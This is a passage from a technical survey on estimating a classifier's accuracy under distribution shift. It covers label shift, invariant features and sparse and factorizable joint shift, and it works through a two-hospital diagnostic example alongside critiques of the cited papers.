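where s is the function of interest, b(x) is a prediction made from the input alone, and the weights are p_t(y)/p_s(y). Under label shift, the second average corrects any bias in the first. Lee and colleagues derive the b that gives the smallest possible variance in large samples. Their experiments estimate counts, means and variances rather than accuracy. In one, they used 421,238 labelled images from 2013 to estimate the number of plankton in 329,832 unlabelled images from 2014. Their 95% interval was 433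 plankton wide, compared with 578 for simple weighting, and both methods put the total at about 39,152.

### What the data can rule out

Unlike covariate shift with overlap, label shift restricts which distributions of target inputs are possible. If the classifier flags 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, its flag rate in B must lie between 30% and 90%. A rate of 20% would require q = −1/6, so with enough scans it would refute the label shift assumption. With few scans, a rate just below 30% could be due to chance. When LEAP's equations give an impossible solution, LEAP returns the possible table that comes closest to satisfying them, so an analyst who looks only at the resulting accuracy could miss the warning.

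A flag rate within the range does not confirm label shift. Suppose 40% of patients in B are ill, most of them at an early stage, so the classifier flags only 60% of the ill. The flag rate is still 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 42%, but the accuracy is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 66%.

Comparing two classifiers is another way to check the label shift assumption. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that under label shift all suitable classifiers should give the same class proportions, so a significant difference suggests that the assumption is wrong. Suppose one classifier's results imply that 20% of B's patients are ill. The classifier that flags 70% of the ill and 10% of the healthy should then flag 22% of B's scans. If it flags 34%, its estimate is that 40% are ill, and the two estimates can't both be right.

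With whole scans and unlimited data, the strictest possible check of label shift is whether the distribution of B's scans is a mixture of the distributions for ill and healthy patients in A. Even if it is, the relationship between scans and labels in B may differ from the one the mixture implies.

When target labels exist, researchers can test directly whether label shift holds. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise objects in street images from Singapore and applied them to images from Boston. The class proportions differed greatly; trailers, for example, made up 0.15% of the objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston. Li and colleagues used the true weights, calculated from the labels, to build sets of plausible labels. Under label shift, these sets should have contained the right label at least 90% of the time, but they did so less often. Li and colleagues conclude that label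 shift probably did not hold, which would mean that some objects of the same class looked different in the two cities. Allowing for uncertainty in the weights raised coverage above 90%, but only because the wider ranges of weights compensated for part of the violation, an effect that shrinks as the samples grow.

### A class the source never contained

Suppose some of B's patients have a new disease that did not exist when A collected its records. The classifier has no label for this disease, so it misclassifies all of these patients. If they make up 10% of patients and the classifier flags none of them, the flag rate of 42% implies that 25% of patients have the old disease and 65% are healthy. The accuracy is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.7 = 68%. If the classifier flags all of them, the accuracy is about 65%. With no limit on how common the new disease is or how often the classifier flags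 it, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 74%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, assume that each known class has the same input distribution in source and target, and that one new class may appear in the target. If every class occurs in the target, the class proportions can be identified only under **weak positivity**, which requires a set of inputs that the new class never produces and on which the distributions of the known classes are linearly independent. An analyst who knew this set could solve for the known classes as before. But the set is unknown, so weak positivity is not sufficient. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which two different sets both satisfy the condition but imply different class proportions.

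They prove that either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. Under **separability**, the new class never produces any kind of input that occurs in the source, and the known classes are linearly independent. If 15% of B's scans are of kinds never seen in A, then 15% of its patients have the new disease, and the administrators can use the remaining scans to solve for the proportions of the known classes.

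**Strong positivity** allows the new class to overlap with the known ones, but requires each known class to have some inputs that no other class produces. Suppose that in A, 10% of ill patients and no healthy ones have one pattern on their scans, while 20% of healthy patients and no ill ones have another. In B, 2% of scans show the first pattern and 13% show the second. If the new disease produces neither pattern, then 0.02/0.10 = 20% of B's patients have the old disease and 0.13/0.20 = 65% are healthy. The other 15% have the new disease, and the accuracy is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.7 = 63.5%.

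When there are many known classes, the errors from estimating each proportion separately add up, and Garg and colleagues found that this approach greatly underestimates the share of the new class. Their method first estimates how common the known classes are relative to one another and reweights the source to match. It then has to estimate only the total share of the target that belongs to the known classes.

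The administrators can't tell from unlabelled scans whether the new disease ever produces either pattern. If it does, some of the scans with those patterns belong to patients with the new disease, so 20% and 65% are only upper limits. The accuracy could then be lower than 63.5% but not higher, as long as the known classes look the same in both hospitals.

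## Do invariant features determine target accuracy?

Covariate shift and label shift are assumptions about the whole scan. If hospital B's scanner produces brighter images than A's, ill patients' scans look different in the two hospitals, and label shift fails even if the disease casts the same shadows. A weaker assumption is that some feature of the scan, h(x), has the same relation to illness in both hospitals, while everything else may change. The feature could be a single bit, such as the flag, or a list of numbers computed inside a network.

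Under **generalised covariate shift**, the probability of each label y given the feature h is the same in the source and target, p_t(y|h) = p_s(y|h), and every value of h in the target also occurs in the source. Under **generalised label shift**, the distribution of h within each class is the same in both, p_t(h|y) = p_s(h|y), and every class in the target also occurs in the source. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the second assumption with handwritten digits, whose outlines could look much the same in two collections even though the images may differ in many other ways.

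### Classifiers that use only the feature

Suppose the classifier's prediction depends on the scan only through h, so f(x) = g(h(x)) for some rule g. Grouping target inputs by their value of h gives

target accuracy = Σ_h p_t(h) · p_t(g(h)|h)

Generalised covariate shift lets us replace the second factor with p_s(g(h)|h), which we can measure in the source. This gives the covariate shift formula with h in place of x. The same substitution extends the label shift method to generalised label shift if the distributions of h within the classes are linearly independent. A constant feature fails this condition. It satisfies generalised label shift for any two populations but provides no information about how common each class is.

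The calculations for hospital B used only the flag, so the 82.25% figure requires only generalised covariate shift, and the 74% figure requires only generalised label shift. The rest of the scan can change in any way.

### Classifiers that use anything else

Suppose a different classifier reads two yes-or-no features from each scan. The first, h, is whether the scan shows a shadow, and the second, s, is whether a radiographer has put a marker on the scan. In both hospitals, half the patients have a shadow, and 75% of those patients are ill, compared with 25% of patients without a shadow. In A, radiographers mark exactly the scans that show a shadow, but in B they mark half the scans with a shadow and half of those without.

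A classifier that predicts illness from the shadow is right 75% of the time in both hospitals. One that uses the marker makes the same predictions in A, so it is also right 75% of the time there. Its accuracy in B depends on which patients the radiographers mark. The table shows three possibilities for 200 patients with a shadow.

| Patients in B with a shadow | Mostly ill patients marked | Marked at random | Healthy patients marked first |
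|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and ill | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Marked and healthy | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Unmarked and ill | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Unmarked and healthy | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Marker is right about | 75% | 50% | 25% |

To see that the first and last columns are the extremes, take any two yes-or-no variables that equal 1 with probabilities a and b, and let j be the probability that both equal 1. Both equal 0 with probability 1 − a − b + j, so they agree with probability 1 − a − b + 2j. Since j can't exceed the smaller of a and b, and can't be below 0 or a + b − 1, the probability of agreement lies between

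|1 − a − b| and 1 − |a − b|

For patients with a shadow, a = 0.5 for the marker and b = 0.75 for illness, so the limits are 25% and 75%. For patients without a shadow, b = 0.25, which gives the same limits. The marker classifier's accuracy in B can therefore be anything from 25% to 75%.

Generalised label shift does not narrow this range. In both hospitals, half the patients are ill and 75% of the ill have a shadow, so the shadow satisfies both generalised assumptions. Neither assumption restricts how the marker relates to illness among patients with the same h.

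In an appendix, Garg and colleagues add a stronger condition, that the label is independent of x given h(x), so nothing else in the scan helps to predict the label once we know h. If this holds in the target, then p_t(y|x) = p_t(y|h(x)). Generalised covariate shift determines the right-hand side directly, and generalised label shift determines it through Bayes' rule once we know the class proportions. Either assumption therefore identifies p_t(y|x) and every classifier's accuracy. In the example, this condition means that the marker is unrelated to illness among patients with the same h, so the middle column applies and the marker classifier's accuracy is 50%.

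Garg and colleagues state that replacing x with h(x) in the weighted formula gives consistent estimates. This works for classifiers that use only h but can fail for others. Here the shadow is equally common in both hospitals, so all the weights are 1 and the estimate for the marker classifier is its accuracy in A, 75%. The correct procedure is to calculate, for each of B's scans, how often A's patients with the same h have the label that the classifier predicts, and then average the results. Among scans with a shadow, a marked scan contributes 75% and an unmarked one 25%. The average over all of B's scans is 50%.

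A's records can refute the stronger condition if another feature in them helps to predict illness when h is known. Here the marker and the shadow never differ in A, so the records can't refute the condition or show which of the two is the invariant feature.

### Features that match but change their meaning

Feature alignment tries to match the source and target feature distributions while keeping source error low. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where both goals are fully met and the classifier is always wrong on the target. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A rule that predicts 1 for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either population.

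Now let the feature be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Its distribution is then uniform between 0 and 1 in both populations, so the two match perfectly. But the label is 1 on the upper half of that interval in the source and on the lower half in the target. At each feature value, any rule based on the feature is wrong in exactly one population, so its source and target errors sum to 1. Matching the distributions has raised the joint error λ from 0 to 1, and unlabelled data can't reveal the increase.

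In that example, matching destroyed a good solution. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that matching can also fail when a perfect feature is available. Each input has two measurements between −1 and 1, which have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The label is 1 when the second measurement is positive. Each measurement has the same uniform distribution in both populations. The rules "the second is positive" and "the first is negative" are both perfect in the source, but in the target the rule using the second measurement is always right and the rule using the first is always wrong. If the target labels were reversed, the rule using the first measurement would be the correct one, but the available data, which don't include target labels, would be the same.

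Johansson and colleagues also point out that covariate shift may hold for the whole input but not for a feature of it, as happened when the administrators ignored patients' ages. Discarding information to make the hospitals look alike can therefore break an assumption that held for the full records.

When the class proportions differ, matching the features makes errors unavoidable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that a classifier based on matched features must predict each label at the same rate in both populations. Suppose 50% of A's patients and 20% of B's are ill, and the classifier predicts illness for a share r of patients in each. Its error is at least |r − 0.5| in A and |r − 0.2| in B, so the two errors sum to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers imperfect matches, but here it guarantees only that the errors sum to at least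 about 4%. In their experiments on digit images, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

Under generalised label shift, a useful feature's distribution should usually differ between source and target when the class proportions differ. If B's flag rate is lower because fewer of its patients are ill, recalibrating the scanner to match A's rate would change what a flag means. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore match the target to a source reweighted to have the target's class proportions. Every feature that satisfies generalised label shift matches after this reweighting, but other features can match too. The marker does, for example, because half the scans in each hospital have it and half the patients in each are ill.

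Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that passing the test is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both populations. Checking this for the target requires target labels. The method also has to estimate the class proportions, and *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) notes that its estimator is guaranteed to work only if the distributions within each class already match. An analyst who learns the feature and the proportions together has no guarantee at the start, when the feature is not yet invariant.

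### When the data single out a suitable feature

Sometimes we can assume that at least one feature on a list of candidates is suitable, and the problem is to find it. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, determine which data this takes for a method that gives each target input the most common label among its nearest source examples, with distances measured in the feature. A suitable feature must have three properties:

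- It keeps all the information needed for the best possible predictions in the source, with a clear gap between the classes.
- It places every target input close to some source input.
- Source and target inputs that it places close together have the same most probable label.

Labelled source data are enough to test the first property, and unlabelled target inputs are enough to test the second. If every candidate with the first property is suitable, source data alone are enough to learn a classifier that is nearly optimal in the target. If some candidates have the first property but not the second, unlabelled target inputs can rule them out. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives a similar example by changing Johansson and colleagues' target so that the first measurement is always 0. Only the second measurement then has the same distribution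 in both populations, so matching finds the right feature.

The third property depends on target labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if any candidate has the first two properties but is unsuitable, every learning method fails for some labeling of the target. Under that labeling, a suitable feature still exists, but the method's error exceeds the best possible by a fixed amount with some fixed probability, however large the sample.

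A few target labels may then be enough. Suppose B's administrators know that either the shadow or the marker keeps its relation to illness and contains all the relevant information, but not which one. The shadow classifier's accuracy in B is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. The administrators could find the true diagnoses of 11 patients whose shadow and marker disagree. The shadow is correct for 75% of such patients in the first case and 25% in the second, so checking whether it is correct for most of the 11 identifies the right case 97% of the time. For longer lists of candidates, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of labels required, in terms of a measure of the list's complexity. When the candidates are the possible choices of K measurements out of D, this measure is at most K log D, so it grows slowly with D.

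### Labels from several populations

Another way to look for invariant features is to collect labelled records from several hospitals and check which features have the same relation to illness in all of them. Researchers call such populations environments. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed in 2016, tests every set of features in this way and keeps the features that appear in every set that passes.

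*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) works out which feature sets should pass with unlimited data. They are exactly the sets that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects, assuming that no environment changes how the label arises from its direct causes and that the environments differ enough for every other set to fail. There are usually several such sets, which is a problem for finding causes but not for estimating accuracy. Any of them gives generalised covariate shift if B also leaves the causal mechanism unchanged and overlap holds, and a larger set covers more classifiers. In diagnosis, however, illness causes the shadow, so no invariant set can include anything from the scan, and the administrators would have to rely on generalised label shift instead.

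The tests can also be unreliable. Patel set them to reject a truly invariant set 5% of the time, but two natural designs rejected it 49% and 100% of the time. The design Patel finally chose was better, though it still rejected too often.

With too few environments, a feature may appear invariant by coincidence. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples in which two sets of features are invariant across two environments, but only one remains invariant when a third is added. Combinations of unstable features can also look stable. Suppose ill patients score higher than healthy ones on two lab measurements, by 2 points and 1 point in one hospital, and by 1 point and 2 points in another. Neither gap is stable, but the gap in the sum of the two scores is 3 points in both hospitals. If the scores vary equally around their averages, a classifier can use the sum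 in the same way in both hospitals and make fewer errors. In a third hospital, ill patients might score 1 point lower on each measurement, so a higher sum would suggest health rather than illness.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this. The method it studies looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the paper's model, each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution. Some features have fixed averages, and others have averages that vary by environment. If inputs are a linear function of the features, the method reliably excludes the varying ones only when there are more environments than varying features, so 100 varying features require at least 101 environments. With fewer environments, there is typically a solution that uses varying features, is also optimal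 in every training environment, and has a lower training error than the solution that uses only fixed features, so the method selects it.

Without linearity, even adding environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only invariant features near the training inputs and all the features elsewhere. With many varying features, it is almost indistinguishable from the invariant classifier in training. In a population far from the training ones, it relies on the varying features for nearly every input. If their relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, its error can exceed 97%. Unlabelled inputs could show that the new population is far away, but not that the relation has reversed.

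The differences between environments matter as well as their number. For a similar linear model, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the unstable features relate to the label in the same way in every environment. Their sufficient condition requires the environments to differ in every unstable direction, which again takes at least one more environment than there are such directions. In one simulation, making the environments more different raised the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%.

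Even when the features are identifiable, finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases where exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of samples but, assuming a related search problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial linear invariant prediction exists is NP-hard, even with only two environments. Both results concern worst cases, and Zhou and colleagues list structures that make the search easier, such as few relevant features.

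Stronger assumptions about how the data arise can greatly reduce the number of environments required. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies a model in which hidden causal factors generate the inputs and each environment changes some of those factors. In this model, the number of environments sufficient to recover the factors grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, even if the analyst doesn't know which factors each environment changes.

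*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) goes further and gives conditions under which several labelled sources and unlabelled target inputs identify the target's whole joint distribution, and therefore every classifier's accuracy on the target. The relation between features and labels can differ between populations, but in each one, including the target, it must be a mixture of the same limited set of patterns. Labels from other hospitals could show whether this holds among them, but it remains an assumption that B follows the same patterns.

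## What if features and labels both shift, or the type of shift is unknown?

Hospital A's records and hospital B's scans have so far led to two values for the classifier's accuracy in B, 82.25% under covariate shift and 74% under label shift. The 80% measured in A lies between them, so the administrators can't tell whether the classifier does better or worse in B.

| Of every 10,000 patients in B | Covariate shift | Label shift |
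|---|---|---|
| Flagged and ill | 3,150 | 1,800 |
| Flagged and healthy | 1,050 | 2,400 |
| Unflagged and ill | 725 | 200 |
| Unflagged and healthy | 5,075 | 5,600 |
| Classifier is right about | 8,225 | 7,400 |

Both columns have 4,200 flagged patients, so the administrators can't decide between them, however many scans they collect. Even if they knew that one of the two assumptions was true, any estimate would have an expected error of at least half the gap, about 4.1 points, in one of the two cases.

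More detailed scans could help only by refuting label shift, since covariate shift with overlap is compatible with any distribution of scans.

### Two bell curves

Garg and colleagues show as a corollary that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method works for every kind of shift. Their example has two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, φ₀ for class 0 and φ₁ for class 1. Class 0 makes up a share α of the source, and the target inputs have the distribution βφ₀ + (1 − β)φ₁, with β different from α. These target inputs could come from label shift, in which case β is the new share of class 0, or from covariate shift.

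To compare the two error rates, start with the inputs for which f predicts 1, where it is wrong if the label is 0. Label shift gives these errors the density βφ₀, and covariate shift gives them the density p_t · αφ₀/p_s. Substituting the two mixtures for p_s and p_t, the difference simplifies to (α − β)φ₀φ₁/p_s. Where f predicts 0, the classes swap roles and the sign reverses. Therefore

error under covariate shift − error under label shift = (α − β) · [∫_{f=1} φ₀φ₁/p_s dx − ∫_{f=0} φ₀φ₁/p_s dx]

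The quantity φ₀φ₁/p_s is largest where the two classes overlap. If class 0 becomes more common under label shift, every ambiguous input becomes more likely to belong to it, which raises the classifier's accuracy where it predicts 0 and lowers it where it predicts 1. Covariate shift doesn't change the probability of each label given the input.

The formula, with sums in place of integrals, also accounts for the gap between the two hospital figures. Class 0 is the healthy patients, so α = 0.5 and β = 0.8. The quantity φ₀φ₁/p_s is 0.3 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.45 for flagged scans and 0.7 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.175 for unflagged ones. The difference in error is therefore −0.3 × (0.45 − 0.175) = −0.0825, or −8.25 percentage points.

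In their appendix, Garg and colleagues give the second integral the wrong sign and conclude, too strongly, that the two errors differ for every classifier. Suppose the classes are equally common in the source, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier's threshold is 0. The two integrals are equal by symmetry, and the accuracy is 84.1% under either assumption, whatever β is. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose accuracy differs under the two assumptions. With β = 0.8, a classifier that always predicts class 0 is right 80% of the time under label shift and 66.5% of the time under covariate shift.

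A method can depend on one of these assumptions without stating it. Amoukou and colleagues present their reweighting method as an alternative to choosing a type of shift, and assume only that some classifier does well in both populations. But their weights depend only on the inputs, so matching the flag rate gives an estimated accuracy of 82.25% for hospital B even under label shift. Their error bound still holds in that case because the joint error λ is 17.75% + 26%, or about 44%, so the bound allows a much larger mistake than the actual 8.25 points. They acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work when λ is large.

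### Sparse joint shift

One response to the conflict is to find a broader assumption that covers both cases. Chen and colleagues propose **sparse joint shift**. Each input has d features, and the labels may shift together with a set I of at most m of them. The remaining features must keep the same distribution given the label and the features in I:

p_t(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_s(x_rest | x_I, y)

With m = 0, this is label shift. It also includes covariate shifts in which only the distribution of a few features changes and everything else, given those features, stays fixed. One example in the paper is a cancer classifier moved from a rich country to a poorer one, where more patients are young and cancer is more common among the old. If the other records have the same distribution in both countries for patients of a given age and diagnosis, only age and the label have shifted.

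Because everything else is fixed, the importance weight depends only on the label and the features in I, and equals p_t(x_I, y)/p_s(x_I, y). Estimating it amounts to solving a separate label shift problem for each combination of values of the shifted features.

Suppose half the patients in each hospital are over 70, and both hospitals also record this. In A, the classifier flags 80% of the older ill patients and 40% of the older healthy ones. Among younger patients, it flags 100% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The overall rates are still 90% for ill patients and 30% for healthy ones. In B, it flags 44% of older patients and 40% of younger ones, or 42% overall.

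If age is the shifted feature, the relation between flags and illness stays the same within each age group. Among B's older patients, 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.44, where q is the share who are ill, so 10% are ill. The same calculation for the younger patients gives 25%. But B's data also fit exactly if the flag is the shifted feature and the age distribution given flag and illness stays the same.

| Patients per 1,000 | Ill, flagged | Ill, unflagged | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, unflagged |
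|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over 70 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| A, younger | 250 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| B if age shifts, over 70 | 40 | 10 | 180 | 270 |
| B if age shifts, younger | 125 | 0 | 75 | 300 |
| B if the flag shifts, over 70 | 120 | 55 | 100 | 225 |
| B if the flag shifts, younger | 150 | 0 | 50 | 300 |

The classifier's accuracy in B is 73.5% if age shifted and 79.5% if the flag did, so knowing that only one feature shifted is not enough to determine that accuracy.

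A third feature could show whether age or the flag shifted. Suppose a blood test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their age and flag, and its relation to illness has not changed. Then 31% of B's flagged older patients should test positive if age shifted, and 53% if the flag shifted. The administrators can compare the actual rate with these two figures without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

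Chen and colleagues' identification theorem generalises this argument. Let the true target have shifted features I and weights w, and let a rival with the same inputs have shifted features J and weights v. Take a group of inputs that agree on every feature in I and J, and let z stand for the remaining features. Within the group, both weights are constant for each class, so equating the two input distributions gives

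Σ_y p_s(z, x_I, x_J, y) · [w(x_I, y) − v(x_J, y)] = 0 for every z

If the functions p_s(z, x_I, x_J, y) are linearly independent across classes, every bracket must be zero, so the rival is the same as the true target. The theorem requires this linear independence for every rival set J of at most m features. The whole target distribution is then identified, and so is every classifier's accuracy.

Linear independence matters because the remaining features have to separate the classes. If the blood test were positive equally often in ill and healthy patients, it could not show which explanation was right. For two classes, the condition means that the remaining features help to predict the label within each group. *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) gives a version that requires this only in some groups, but in any group where it fails, the share of ill patients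 may be impossible to determine.

The condition also limits how many features may shift. Chen and colleagues point out that if m is more than half of d, I and J can together include every feature, leaving none to compare. This can also happen when m is exactly half of d, as in the example with age and the flag.

### More freedom for the features, less evidence

Tasche proves that if sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set. A cautious analyst might therefore allow for shift in many features to be sure of including the right ones, but each feature added to the set leaves one fewer to help identify the target.

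*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) removes the ambiguity between rival sets of shifted features by having the analyst choose the set, z, in advance. The method allows the probability of each label given z to change, but assumes that the other features keep their distribution given z and the label. The administrators would need good reason from outside the data to choose age, but if they had it, 73.5% would be the only answer left.

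Tasche also works out when sparse joint shift agrees with covariate shift. This depends mainly on whether the other features have the same distribution given the shifted ones in both populations, which can be checked with unlabelled data. If they do, then under a rank condition like the one above, either both assumptions hold or neither does, and Tasche suggests using covariate shift because it is easier to handle. The example fails this check, because the flag rate among older patients fell from 60% in A to 44% in B. Assuming covariate shift on age and the flag together gives an accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 73.5% if age shifted with the labels.

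### Estimating a sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues' estimator, SEES, finds weights that depend on the label and only a few features, and that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs as closely as possible. It then applies those weights to the classifier's correct predictions in the source. For continuous features, SEES-c builds the weights from simple functions and uses a penalty to control how many features affect them. For discrete features, SEES-d tries every set of m features, solves a least-squares problem for each, and keeps the set with the best match. It also includes the classifier's prediction among the quantities to match, because an accurate prediction helps separate the classes.

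A case study with Israeli COVID-19 tests simulated a variant that was more harmful to older people. In the source data, 40% of tests were positive in each age group. In the target data, 80% were positive among older people and 50% among younger people. The classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 points between the source and the target.

| Method | Assumption | Estimated change in accuracy, points |
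|---|---|---|
| SEES-d | Sparse joint shift | 16.7 |
| SEES-c | Sparse joint shift | 18.4 |
| Black box shift estimation | Label shift | 26.3 |
| KLIEP, a weighting method | Covariate shift | 1.6 |

The simulation was designed to satisfy sparse joint shift, so it favoured SEES. The 16.7 may also be partly due to chance. Over 200 repetitions, the variance of the SEES-d estimate was 0.0033, which Chen and colleagues call small. If they measured the change as a fraction, as seems likely, the standard deviation was 5.7 points, compared with only about 0.4 points for SEES-c.

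The more informative tests use real shifts in US census data, which were not constructed to satisfy the assumption. Chen and colleagues trained a model on one region or year and estimated its accuracy on another. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Prediction task | SEES-c | SEES-d | Label shift method | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, across regions | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
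| Income, across states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance cover, across years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c was the most accurate on all three tasks, though by a much smaller margin than in the simulations. The label shift method was slightly more accurate than SEES-d on the third task. Because of their extra flexibility, both versions of SEES did slightly worse than the method designed for label shift when only the labels shifted.

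SEES-d requires the analyst to specify how many features shifted. In a test where three features shifted, its error changed little when this number was set between two and five, and rose more outside that range. The higher of these settings exceed the theorem's limit, so the method can work without the guarantee, but an analyst without target labels can't tell when it has worked.

Tasche's more basic objection to choosing the set that fits best is that a better fit does not show that the assumption is right. Covariate shift, for instance, always fits the target inputs exactly. SEES-d also scores candidate sets on different collections of features, so the scores are not strictly comparable, and it may miss the best set.

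### Factorizable joint shift

Another way to combine the two classic assumptions is to multiply their weights. Under **factorizable joint shift**, the importance weight is a function of the input times a function of the label:

p_t(x,y)/p_s(x,y) = g(x) · b(y)

If b is constant, this is covariate shift, and if g is constant, it is label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that every shift of this form is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Perhaps the disease first became rarer around hospital B, and then doctors there began referring fewer patients with suspicious scans. Both changes would lower the flag rate, and we can't tell from the 42% how much of the fall each one caused.

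Tasche (2022) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that, with two classes and mild conditions on the source, the same target inputs are compatible with every share of ill patients strictly between 0 and 1. Each share corresponds to exactly one factorizable shift.

The two-hospital example needs only one extra number, the ratio b of the label weight for ill patients to that for healthy ones. In A, the odds of illness are 3 to 1 for flagged patients and 1 to 7 for unflagged ones. A factorizable shift multiplies both odds by b, so

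accuracy in B = 0.42 × 3b/(1 + 3b) + 0.58 × 7/(7 + b)

| b | Share of B's patients who are ill | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 66.9% |
| 0.25 (label shift) | 20.0% | 74.0% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 38.75% | 82.25% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 84.3% | 56.3% |

Every row has a flag rate of 42%, but the accuracy ranges from just above 42% to 82.4% over all positive values of b. An assumption that includes both covariate shift and label shift therefore allows the accuracy that each one gives, every value in between, and many lower values.

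The assumption still fixes how strongly a flag is associated with illness. The odds of illness are 21 times as high for flagged patients as for unflagged ones in A, so the same must be true in B. If the administrators learn the share of ill patients in B from a disease registry, they can determine the accuracy. A share of 30% would give an accuracy of 79.8%, even though that share would rule out both covariate shift and label shift.

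An algorithm that returns a single factorizable shift without such information must select it by some other rule. One example is joint importance aligning, which He and colleagues proposed in 2021 along with this type of shift. Tasche notes that the method's version for unlabelled targets tends towards covariate shift, and that its objective appears to assume covariate shift implicitly.

### General conditional shift

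Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, restore a single answer by restricting the two factors. They let the distribution of inputs within each class change, as symptoms of known diseases did after COVID-19 appeared, but only by a factor h that is the same for every class:

p_t(x|y) = h(x) · p_s(x|y)

Factorizable joint shift also allows a separate constant for each class, and general conditional shift sets all these constants to 1. Lang and Liu prove that the target's whole joint distribution is then identified under three further conditions:

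- For every factor the analyst allows, multiplying it by each class's source distribution gives a proper probability distribution.
- The source distributions of the classes are linearly independent.
- Every class occurs in the target.

With one-bit scans, the first condition requires 0.9h₁ + 0.1h₀ = 1 for the ill and 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₀ = 1 for the healthy, where h₁ is the factor for flagged scans and h₀ the factor for unflagged ones. The only solution is h₁ = h₀ = 1, so the new assumption reduces to label shift and the accuracy is 74%. If scans had high, medium and low scores, there would be three factors but still only two equations, so medium scores could become rarer among both the ill and the healthy, as might happen with a sharper scanner.

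To see why the answer is unique, write q_y for the share of class y in the target. The assumption implies

h(x) = p_t(x) / Σ_y q_y · p_s(x|y)

Requiring h to average 1 within each class gives the same equations that the likelihood method solves under label shift. Linear independence ensures that these equations have only one solution. Lang and Liu can therefore estimate the class proportions by likelihood without estimating h.

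General conditional shift excludes most covariate shifts. Selecting patients by their scans multiplies both classes' distributions by the same function of the scan, but the normalizing constants differ if it selects a larger fraction of the healthy than of the ill. In the two-hospital example, covariate shift violates the assumption because it lowers the share of ill patients from 50% to 38.75%. The method therefore can't help the administrators choose between accuracies of 82.25% and 74%, because its assumption already rules out the covariate shift that gives 82.25%.

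The assumption is also much harder to refute from data than label shift, because whenever the likelihood equations have a solution in which every class occurs, the formula above gives an h that makes B's scans fit perfectly. The freedom to choose h also lets the method handle changes that label shift forbids.

### What each freedom costs

Counting unknowns shows why each additional way the distribution can shift needs a matching assumption. With n possible inputs and K classes, the target's joint distribution has nK − 1 unknowns, because the probabilities must sum to one. Unlimited unlabeled target inputs provide only n − 1 equations, so n(K − 1) unknowns remain.

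| Assumption | Unknown numbers | Left undetermined by the target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | nK − 1 | n(K − 1) |
| Covariate shift | n − 1 | 0 |
| Label shift | K − 1 | 0, if the classes' distributions are linearly independent |
| Factorizable joint shift | n + K − 2 | K − 1 |
| General conditional shift | n − 1 | 0, under Lang and Liu's conditions |

Factorizable joint shift leaves K − 1 constants undetermined, as many as are needed to specify the proportions of the K classes. A registry can supply those proportions, or the analyst can fix the constants. Sparse joint shift lets the labels and some features shift freely, but it holds the other features fixed and requires them to separate the classes.

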